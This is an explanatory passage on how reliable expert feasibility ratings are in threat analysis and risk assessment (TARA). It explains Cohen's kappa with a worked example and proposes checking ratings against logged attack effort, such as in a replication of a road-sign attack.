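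In a direct test, several experts would independently rate the same attacks. Benyahya and colleagues report a lack of research on experts' objectivity in TARA. The closest evidence they cite is from a workshop run by Khastgir and colleagues on hazard analysis, the corresponding procedure for accidents, where experts' experience and cultural biases influenced their ratings. Experts make similar judgements in TARA, so the same influences probably affect those ratings too, but the workshop does not show by how much.

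Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two experts gave 60 of 100 attacks the same feasibility rating, and chance alone would produce 35 matches, kappa would be 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Calculating kappa for each of the five factors, as well as for the final rating, would show a company which factors to investigate. Experts might agree about equipment, for example, but not about access.

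Experts who have read the same papers may make the same mistake, so agreement among them would not prove that their ratings are right. To check accuracy, researchers would need records of how much effort attacks actually took. Hamon and Junklewitz's attempt to repeat a published road-sign attack would have been a good test case if they had logged their hours. Experts could have read the original paper and estimated the time and skill required, and researchers could have compared those estimates with the log.
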